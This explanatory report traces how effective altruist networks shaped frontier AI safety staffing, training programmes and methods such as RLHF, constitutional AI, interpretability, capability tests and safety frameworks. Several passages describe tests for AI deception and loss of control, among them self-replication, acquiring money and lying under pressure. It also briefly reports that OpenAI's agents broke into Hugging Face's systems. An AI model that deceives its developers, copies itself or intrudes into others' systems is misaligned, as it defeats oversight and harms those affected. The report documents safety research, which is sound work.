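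In a discussion under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a member of the team said it had 30 to 50 people in 2024, depending on who is counted. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, which implies that it had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

Much of Google's frontier safety work now happens outside Google DeepMind's dedicated safety team. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) call their group the main one at Google DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, but say that frontier safety has spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". These teams help assess severe risks under the company's frontier safety framework. The safety team used to avoid the day-to-day problems of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because those problems seemed poor guides to future dangers. It now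 works closely with the Gemini teams, partly because models not much more advanced than today's could soon be speeding up AI research. Its researchers have helped equip Gemini with probes, small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

Google pays for all this, since DeepMind is a subsidiary of a for-profit company, as Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* notes. If the team has doubled since 2024 to 100 people, and each costs $600,000 a year, the top figure in the earlier estimate of company safety spending, the total would be $60 million a year. That is about 0.06% of the roughly $100 billion profit that Google's parent, Alphabet, made in 2024. Safety experiments can use a lot of computing power, but Alphabet could easily afford even ten times that sum.

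The team does not need EA money, and it would be hurt far more if Google cut it than if every EA donor left. Shah, who heads the team, also seems to see the main constraint as inside the company. He thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, and he told Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that getting safety work done amid a frontier company's competing demands was a bigger challenge than working out what work to do.

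EA-linked groups still help in other ways. The team worked with Epoch AI on a method for combining many benchmarks into one measure of a model's abilities, and uses it to decide which models most need a safety assessment. It built one of its sabotage tests on Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. It has advised more than 70 outside research projects in two years, which lets it assess possible recruits. If EA funders stopped training young safety researchers, Google could pay to train its own, but it would probably have fewer experienced people to hire for a few years.

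## How many safety staff came through effective altruist and rationalist networks?

Nobody has counted how many safety staff came through these networks. Frontier developers do not publish where their safety staff came from, and most of the data track people from training programmes into jobs. A very rough estimate is that a third to a half of full-time AI safety workers went through a fellowship of the kind that EA donors pay for. The share who call themselves effective altruists is smaller, but nobody has a good figure for it.

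80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full-time on AI safety at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and grew out of effective altruism. It has a stake in the subject because it wants more people to recruit for the field. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, according to its *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

### From a student group to a lab

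Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, took nearly every step of the usual route. When he started at Harvard, someone gave him *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival. He joined a group of seven to ten students who met weekly to discuss such threats, and went to a long workshop in California. The next winter he attended an interpretability bootcamp, which led to an internship at Redwood Research. He then ran Harvard's AI safety group, worked with the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI. Wu said that members of the Harvard group "made sure to bump me to apply to things", and that this made him much more likely to continue.

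His story is one of nine in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, who makes grants for recruitment and training at Coefficient Giving. She says she partly cherry-picked the stories.

Two surveys give a wider view of how people start. Open Philanthropy ran the first in 2020 and got 217 responses. It mostly invited people its staff and advisers knew and thought promising, and they worked on the long-run future in general, not only on AI. Half had come across EA or related ideas by age 20. A friend or other personal contact played some part in 36% of introductions. Of the credit given to EA groups of all kinds, 40% to 55% went to those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, according to Rose in *Introduction & Takeaways*.

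The second survey, in 2023, covered 329 people, including employees of AI companies and safety organisations and some newcomers. Each listed the four most important influences on their career. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% an EA conference and 11% Yudkowsky's writing. 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

That 60% is probably too high for the field as a whole. Bergal says her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations that do the recruiting, and that people may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. The answers also mainly reflect 2020 to 2022. Bergal thinks many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and that newcomers now more often discover the subject directly.

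BlueDot Impact's introductory courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs, according to 80,000 Hours. The second figure is hard to reconcile with a field of just over a thousand people, unless almost everyone in it took a BlueDot course. That figure is probably based on a broader definition of a safety job, and the field has grown since 2025.

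The best-known fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which Stanford students started in 2021 as a part-time project. Fellows spend 12 weeks on research with a mentor from an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute. They receive a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 got offers. By then MATS had supported more than 500 researchers. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of about 2,000 research fellows across all programmes in 2026.

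MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports a similar result from MATS's 2024 survey. Clay also found a similar result in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, after going through the LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. A third of those people were from MATS.

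| Data | People | Who is likely to be missing | Working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | The 54% of alumni who did not reply | 78% |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 123 | Less engaged and less successful alumni | 50% to over 80%, depending on the cohort |
| Clay's LinkedIn data | 647 | People who do not list their fellowship | about 80% |

These figures all tend to overcount people who stayed in AI safety, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate. Someone who left the field for a bank has little reason to answer a MATS survey or list the fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay also judged by eye who counted as working on AI safety, and calls the result a rough indication. MATS treats the 2025 survey as an upper bound on its impact.

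Many people live on grants or work for a nonprofit between training and a permanent job. Marius Hobbhahn was doing a PhD in machine learning in 2022 when the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant to work on AI safety on the side. He told Bergal that with a grant there was "no excuse anymore". He then paused the PhD and went to MATS, where he developed the plan for Apollo Research and found some of its first staff. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 for this kind of recruitment and training.

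Only some of these people go on to work at a frontier developer. Most of the alumni Clay counted as working on AI safety were at nonprofits. Nina Panickssery, however, joined Anthropic as a research scientist after spending the summer of 2023 at MATS with Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as her mentor.

Some fellows go on to capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. Clay guessed that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. A commenter who seems to speak for MATS wrote under Bergal's post that MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio would put about 10% in capabilities. The two kinds of work can be hard to separate, though. One of the three alumni who chose "capabilities" in the 2024 survey described the job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

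Clay's data also allow a guess at the loose share of the whole field. If 80% of his 647 people work on AI safety, that is about 520, or 35% to 52% of a field of 1,000 to 1,500. Some of the 520 are journalists or policy specialists, but Clay also missed every alumnus who doesn't mention the fellowship online. The loose share also includes people who never did a fellowship but once had an EA grant or a job at an EA-funded nonprofit, so it is probably well over half. It would be much lower if the total included all the Google engineers who now help with safety assessments as part of another job.

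### Who has led safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI?

Leaders have disproportionate influence because they choose the problems and hire the staff. The nine people below are prominent cases, not a random sample.

| Person | Position | Documented tie | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 | Advised Open Philanthropy | Yes | Probably |
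| Chris Olah | Anthropic co-founder, interpretability | Interviews with 80,000 Hours | Borderline | Unclear |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment research, Anthropic | Worked at Yudkowsky's institute | Yes | Yes |
| Jan Leike | Co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic | Fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute | Yes | Unclear |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led the Superalignment team | None known | No | No |
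| Holden Karnofsky | Staff member, Anthropic | Co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy | Yes | Yes |
| Joe Carlsmith | Claude's constitution, Anthropic | Worked at Open Philanthropy | Yes | Probably |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Signed an EA giving pledge | Yes | Says no |
| Daniela Amodei | President, Anthropic | Expressed enthusiasm for EA in 2017 | Yes | Says no |

Christiano used to write a blog called *Rational Altruist* about how to do the most good, so saying he "probably" came through these networks is cautious. After FTX collapsed, Hubinger wrote on the EA Forum, as a member of the EA community, that the community must condemn fraud in the service of EA. Olah is harder to classify. He came to OpenAI from Google Brain, and giving interviews to an EA organisation is a weak connection.

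Sutskever earned his doctorate in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and then worked at Google. He was OpenAI's research director when Open Philanthropy gave it a $30 million grant, but counting him as EA-linked for that reason would mean counting everyone else who worked there at the time.

Carlsmith's career shows how EA money can still matter after it stops paying someone's salary. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019 and came to lead a team that investigated whether powerful AI would arrive soon and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) called it a privilege to have had the time to work out what he thought. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Anthropic now pays him, but EA donors funded the nearly seven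 years in which he developed his expertise.

### The Amodeis and effective altruism

Dario Amodei took an interest in GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do, in 2008, according to a New York Times investigation that Shultz describes. In 2010 he wrote a guest post for its blog about which of two charities to give $10,000 to. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income, according to the EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. He later advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

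In 2023 he told a New York Times podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it." Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term." Shultz finds this absurd and points out that she is married to Karnofsky. Her marriage isn't evidence of what she believes, but the couple's 2017 wedding website described them both as excited about effective altruism.

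The Amodeis may have a motive for their denials, as Shultz suggests, since Bankman-Fried disgraced the movement. But the strict definition depends on what people call themselves, so their denials count even if they had a reason to make them. On that basis, four of the nine people in the table are EA-linked in the strict sense, counting the two marked "probably". Rejecting the denials would raise the count to six. The loose count is seven either way, or eight with Olah.

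The denials are also weak evidence of where the Amodeis' ideas came from. A decade before he founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei was comparing charities by how many lives they saved. If the claim about China is that its labs lack leaders who learned to reason this way, his history supports it, whatever he calls himself now.

### What happened when OpenAI's safety leaders left

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, in July 2023. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

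Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. Some members stayed and joined other research teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team that spring, told Fortune in August that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI and was down to about 16.

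This kind of safety work did shrink when they left, but it is hard to blame the departures because, by Leike's account, the company had already left the team short of computing power before he resigned. That suggests he left because safety work was already declining. The episode is also a poor test of dependence on EA, since only one of the two leaders had any EA ties, and those were loose. Even if OpenAI had been full of effective altruists, safety work would still have depended on executives to provide computing power.

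The industry lost less of this work than OpenAI did, because some of it moved to other companies. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had taken over alignment after him, also joined Anthropic but stayed only about six months. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

People from a mix of backgrounds continued OpenAI's safety work. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor known for cryptography and complexity theory, and Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder with no obvious EA background, worked on a new safety training method that OpenAI published in December 2024. Wu later arrived by the student route. The departures ended a large, separate team with a long-term goal and a publicly promised share of the company's computing power, but OpenAI still does frontier safety work, such as testing its models for dangerous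 capabilities.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September was the most famous departure of 2026, had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) rather than on a safety team. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Noah Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that he thought Anthropic was trying its best. His reply doesn't show how most staff think, but Coxon's case shows that some people outside safety teams also have strong fears about AI.

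### Were they worried already?

People who already fear AI have good reason to seek out effective altruists. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient, decided in high school that human-level AI would come in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well. He didn't know anyone was working on this until he met the AI safety community at Harvard. Adam Kaufman of Redwood had also thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but he didn't expect to live to see it. The community gave both men colleagues and a career, and it made the problem seem more urgent to Kaufman, but both already had the basic idea.

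Neel Nanda, by contrast, would probably have become a trader without effective altruist and rationalist networks. He discovered LessWrong and effective altruism through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he read at 14. At Cambridge he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague." A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out more, and he turned down the trading firm Jane Street for a year of internships. He then worked at Anthropic and is now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind.

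Surveys of people who stayed in the field cannot show which kind of story is more common. Rose concedes that the 2020 survey consists mostly of success stories and captures very little about people who turned back. Until about 2023, people who wanted to research AI catastrophe outside a company or university also had almost no options except programmes with EA money, so nearly everyone who tried would have formed a loose tie to EA, whatever had first worried them.

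The people concerned give very different accounts of how much the programmes mattered. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient guessed that her friends at Oxford got her interested in AI safety about six months sooner. Hazell, who had a Coefficient grant and a fellowship, thinks he would probably have gone into AI governance anyway, but more slowly. Hobbhahn is sure that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

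80,000 Hours estimates that BlueDot's courses added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers to AI safety, assuming they made each of the 1,000 alumni now in the field about 10% more likely to join. At 1% the figure would be 10 careers, and at 50% it would be 500. MATS could estimate its own effect more precisely by checking how many of the applicants it nearly accepted find safety jobs anyway. For the summer 2026 programme alone, it turned away about 2,000 people who already wanted to work on AI safety, and some of them must have come very close to a place. If most of those near misses find safety jobs, MATS's 80% placement rate owes more to selection than to training.

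## Which safety methods began with effective altruists and rationalists?

People with EA ties helped develop all five of the methods that make up much of today's frontier safety work, though any lab can copy a published method without hiring its inventors. If people with EA ties had not been involved, companies would probably still have learned to train models on human preferences and written principles within a year or two. Tests for loss of control, and company rules based on those tests, would have taken longer.

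### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula that scores behaviour, and nobody can write a good formula for a helpful answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and robot simulations and asked which they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The agent then trained to get high scores from the reward model.

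If the reward model gives two clips the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will choose either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as with the true scoring formula. One learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour.

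OpenAI employed three of the paper's six authors, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, and DeepMind employed the other three, including Legg. Open Philanthropy had recommended its grant to OpenAI only three months before the paper appeared, so EA money can't have paid for much of the work. EA and rationalist ideas mattered more, as Christiano had been writing about this approach since 2015 and saw it as a first step towards supervising systems too capable for people to judge unaided.

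The method came from universities. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm took "the same basic approach" as papers by Riad Akrour and others in France from 2012 and 2014, and the formula for predicting choices goes back to two statisticians in 1952. The earlier experiments used small problems, but the 2017 paper showed that the method also worked with large neural networks. For an Atari game, computing cost only about $25 and labelling cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

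RLHF is now routine. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts RLHF and a simpler variant that needs no separate reward model as successes, then discusses the drawbacks of relying only on human feedback. Developers pay for RLHF because it makes their products usable, so it no longer needs EA support.

### Training on written principles

RLHF usually takes tens of thousands of human judgements, whose combined effect is hard to summarise. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the judgements about harm with a short list of written principles. The model first answered a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. After training on the rewritten answers, the model produced pairs of new ones, and an AI picked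 the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. Those choices trained a reward model, and the rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

Humans still supplied 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. They made 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, and an AI made 182,831 about harm. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as less harmful than models trained on human labels alone. It almost never dodged a question, although too much training made it preachy.

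The main ideas came from Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic, in discussion with Bai and the philosopher Amanda Askell. EA-linked investors had supplied most of Anthropic's capital by then, so EA money mattered far more here than for RLHF. But others were developing similar methods around the same time or earlier. Three months before, DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with written rules and people's judgments of whether it had broken them. Other researchers had already tried having models criticise their own outputs.

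Anthropic still trains its models this way, and EA people still shape the principles. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons for each value. Anthropic thinks models apply principles better when they know the reasons for them. Karnofsky and Olah are among the document's authors.

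The method has also reached labs with weaker EA ties or none. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that OpenAI applies similar feedback in deliberative alignment, the safety training method that Barak and Zaremba worked on. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek, in China, used "the constitutional AI approach" for questions whose answers no program can check, and that this greatly improved the model's results in subjective evaluations. DeepSeek apparently didn't need effective altruists to adopt the technique, but the report describes the gain as better performance and does not mention catastrophic risk in that discussion.

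### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers may search for the input that most strongly activates one part of a network, which hints at what that part detects. They may also trace how several parts together perform a step of a calculation, then switch one part off to see whether the result changes as expected. Researchers call this detailed reverse-engineering mechanistic interpretability.

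University researchers began interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, without EA involvement. By 2009, Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal was searching for inputs that strongly activate particular neurons, and in 2013 teams at Oxford and New York University published ways of visualising image networks. Chris Olah built on this work at Google. He then led a team at OpenAI that argued in 2020 that people could reverse-engineer networks piece by piece. He later applied the idea to language models at Anthropic. His EA ties are borderline, but EA-linked investors funded Anthropic's early research, and fellowships such as MATS have trained many of the field's newer researchers.

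Developers now support much of the work themselves. Anthropic uses interpretability to check its models' alignment, and Google has built probes into Gemini's defences. But in late 2025 Google DeepMind said it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, according to the publication Transformer.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers choose a severe harm, list the tasks someone would have to complete to cause it, and see how many the model can do or help with. They try to get the best performance they can from the model, since a low score means little if better prompting would have raised it. To assess biological weapons risk, they may compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. To assess loss-of-control risk, they check whether an agent can get money, copy itself to other computers and cope with unexpected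 obstacles.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made the general case for such tests. It also called for "alignment evaluations", which examine whether a model is inclined to use its abilities to cause harm. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. Several authors, including Christiano, Dafoe and Leung, had EA ties, but Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, was also a co-author. Christiano's Alignment Research Center, with money from Open Philanthropy, had already tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication.

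Testing whether AI could help someone make weapons has at least one clear precedent from outside effective altruism and rationalism. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to consider how someone might misuse its drug-discovery software. The company's researchers changed the software to favor toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers published the result in 2022. Tests of whether a model could escape human control have no equally clear precedent from outside these groups.

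Company staff and government institutes now run many of these tests. EA money remains important for independent tests, especially those for deception and loss of control, in which Apollo and METR specialise.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework sets rules for how a developer responds to test results. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer should state in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, how it would test for them, and what it would do if it found them. For example, if a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the developer would not deploy it until it could stop users from getting that help. The developer would also not develop more capable models of the same kind until its security was good enough to keep terrorists from stealing this one.

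Responsible scaling policies have the clearest EA origin of the five methods. METR credited Christiano with much of the content of its proposal and thanked Karnofsky for help with the framing. Anthropic published the first company policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's proposal, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and METR, then called ARC Evals, were developing. The policy's components came from other fields. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and compared its tests to those that cars and aircraft must pass before sale.

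These frameworks no longer depend on EA to survive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one and quotes a California law that requires large developers to publish one.

EA people have also helped to loosen the rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause unilaterally from its policy, arguing that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies would take the lead. Karnofsky led the work on the new version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

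METR's 2023 proposal had allowed something similar. A developer could continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk, but only after it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

### Two fields that grew up without EA

Adversarial robustness is the study of inputs designed to fool a model. University researchers were studying how spammers evade filters in 2004. In 2013 a team from Google and several universities found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it. Academics then worked out how to make networks resist such attacks by training on them. The same kind of research now helps developers find prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. EA donors have supported some of this research, for instance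 at FAR.AI, but they started well after the field began.

Fairness research asks whether a system treats some groups worse than others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The software was wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Their study isn't frontier safety work in the narrow sense, but it shows that researchers without EA money can find a harm, measure it and press companies to fix it. It also helped that anyone with a set of photographs could check the result.

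### Would engineers have invented the methods anyway?

The delays in this table are rough guesses about how much later each practice would have become established if nobody with EA or rationalist ties had worked on it or paid for it.

| Practice | EA role in origin | EA role in upkeep | Likely delay without EA | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Medium | Very small | 1–2 years | Universities had the method, and chatbots needed it |
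| Training on written principles | Large in money, smaller in ideas | Large at Anthropic, small elsewhere | About 1 year | DeepMind already used written rules, and AI labels save money |
| Interpretability | None at first, large for language models | Medium | None for the field, 1–3 years for reverse-engineering language models | Universities began it, but the detailed work needed patient funding |
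| Tests for help with weapons or hacking | Large | Medium | About 1 year | Governments and security experts already worried about both |
| Tests for deception or loss of control | Very large | Large | 2–4 years | Few others were looking, and customers did not ask |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Very large | Small | 1–3 years | Other industries had similar rules, but no AI law required them |
| Adversarial robustness | None | Small | None | Universities and Google developed it |
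| Fairness research | None | None | None | Universities developed it |

The argument that engineers would have needed these methods anyway is strongest for RLHF, because a model that ignores instructions immediately disappoints its users and the company loses sales. Christiano himself thinks somebody was bound to develop RLHF eventually.

However, the leading chatbots trained with RLHF before ChatGPT came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which all employed people who had worked with Christiano. This suggests that one group more likely spread the idea than that several invented it independently. It is a good reason to estimate the delay at a year or two rather than zero. The estimate shouldn't be much longer, because ChatGPT's success would have led every competitor to look for ways to make models more obliging.

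Tests for deception and loss of control are different, because a model that would deceive its developers only in rare circumstances looks just like an honest one to a customer. The company pays for the tests, and a bad result may delay a product. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy. According to GovAI, the old version discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, since this would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. If a company that wrote such rules voluntarily felt that pressure, one with no prior interest in the problem would have had little reason to start testing for it.

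Engineers would eventually have needed these tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, more than three years after the first replication tests on GPT-4. A company that waited for an incident like that to start testing would have started about then. The estimate begins at two years because smaller failures, or warnings from scientists outside EA, could well have prompted some companies to start earlier.

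Companies without EA ties might also have chosen different tests. Eleven of the twelve frameworks METR compared cover chemical or biological weapons, but only about five name loss of control, misalignment or autonomy as a separate risk. This count is a crude measure, since Anthropic isn't one of the five but does test for sabotage. Still, governments and the public already understood the danger of weapons.

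### Did effective altruists crowd out other questions?

Some critics accept that EA built much of the field but think this was bad. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, argued that rich donors were steering research towards hypothetical superintelligence while the companies they backed built systems that were already hurting people.

Others complain about priorities within safety research. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". University researchers who study language models told the publication that newcomers ignore mainstream conferences and so keep reinventing existing methods. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote in a 2024 paper that the subject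 appeals to people partly because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

Research on AI deception has drawn a similar complaint. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme, and that these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. Several of the critics work at the UK AI Security Institute and take the risk seriously. They want better experiments with proper controls.

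Defenders reply that EA money mostly added to total funding. 80,000 Hours doubts that AI safety would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment and funding. The defenders' reply answers the charge about money fairly well, because a donor who fears extinction would probably not have paid for fairness research instead, and American science agencies have shown little interest in alignment. People who work on present-day harms also have their own communities, which *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes as parallel to the EA one.

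Public attention is scarcer than money, but the evidence on attention also favours the defenders. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The result may not apply to ministers or journalists, who have limited time.

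The narrower complaint about priorities is harder to answer. A student who spends three years on mechanistic interpretability can't spend them on robustness, and the preferences of the few dozen people who direct the grants will affect which one the student chooses. Those people don't all agree, however. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of Hendrycks's center, and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published his criticism.

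## What do Western developers with few effective altruist ties do about safety?

Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere have all published rules on severe AI risks. Effective altruists founded none of these companies and did not provide most of their money, but they helped design the pattern that the rules mostly follow. The companies do some frontier safety work, though generally less than Anthropic and OpenAI.

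### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were among them, and Nvidia joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to explain how it would assess severe risks, at what thresholds those risks would become intolerable without better safeguards, and what it would do as a model approached those thresholds. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

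The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. None of the six had a framework before Seoul. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere published theirs around the Paris deadline, and xAI published a draft, which it completed in August. The timing suggests that these companies published because they had publicly promised governments they would, whoever had the idea first.

Twelve developers' frameworks scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which calculated that a company adopting the best practice of every rival would get 54%, three times the median score. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or to check afterwards whether it had done it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of an international scientific report, likewise describes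 implementation as mixed and hard to verify.

### How much did they borrow?

The steps requested in the Seoul text were much the same as those METR had proposed eight months earlier and Anthropic had already adopted. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine frameworks, including those of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Amazon's term "critical capability thresholds" also closely resembles Google's earlier "critical capability levels".

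xAI borrowed a test as well. Its August 2025 framework measured the risk of losing control partly with MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. xAI would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases. The EA-funded Center for AI Safety created MASK with the data company Scale AI, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI. The limit is loose, but an outsider can at least check it.

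Nvidia and Cohere moved furthest from the METR and Anthropic template. Nvidia rates each model by its abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. METR notes that both companies emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of concentrating only on catastrophic ones. This is modest evidence that, without the template to copy, companies would still have written rules but aimed them at more ordinary harms.

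Safety frameworks have since become easier to copy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as if by an imaginary developer and covers evaluations, monitoring, outside assessors and who is responsible for what. A legal department could adapt it without employing anyone with effective altruist ties.

### What the six companies do

| Company | Severe risks in its framework | Tests and outside checks | Safety research and staff |
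|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Weapons, hacking, advanced autonomy | Benchmarks first, then deeper tests if a model looks close to a threshold | Red team since 2018; helps fund Britain's Alignment Project |
| Meta | Weapons and hacking at first; loss of control added later | METR studied its internal agents in 2026; rewards outsiders for reporting catastrophic flaws | Free safety filters and hacking tests |
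| Amazon | Weapons, hacking, automated AI research | Benchmarks, expert attacks and trials with people; has worked with METR | Pays university teams to attack and defend AI systems |
| xAI | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | Mostly benchmarks; no data on AI research ability | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| Nvidia | Varies with the model's abilities and use | Developing 12 benchmarks with Gray Swan | Free tools for finding and blocking attacks |
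| Cohere | Mainly harms in business use | Tests aimed at its customers' needs | Research on safety in many languages |

None of the six seems to publish how many people it employs on frontier safety, so nobody can compare their teams with Google DeepMind's.

Amazon does safety work despite having few EA ties. In 2025 it tested Nova Premier, then its most capable model, for help with weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Experts red-teamed the model, and Amazon compared how people did on dangerous tasks with and without it. Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release. It also gave ten university teams $250,000 each for a contest in which some built secure coding assistants and others tried to break them. Its EA ties include METR, one of the outside groups that helped with the Nova tests, and Anthropic, of which Amazon owns about a seventh.

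Microsoft's safety work comes more from computer security. Its AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find flaws, started four years before ChatGPT, and by January 2025 it had examined more than 100 products that generate text or images. For years Microsoft's most powerful products ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had already done many of the tests for severe risks. Microsoft now also trains its own large models under the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.

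Companies with security teams, cloud customers and lawyers evidently learned to look for attacks without help from effective altruists. They have published much less on whether a model might deceive its developers or resist correction.

### The AI Safety Index

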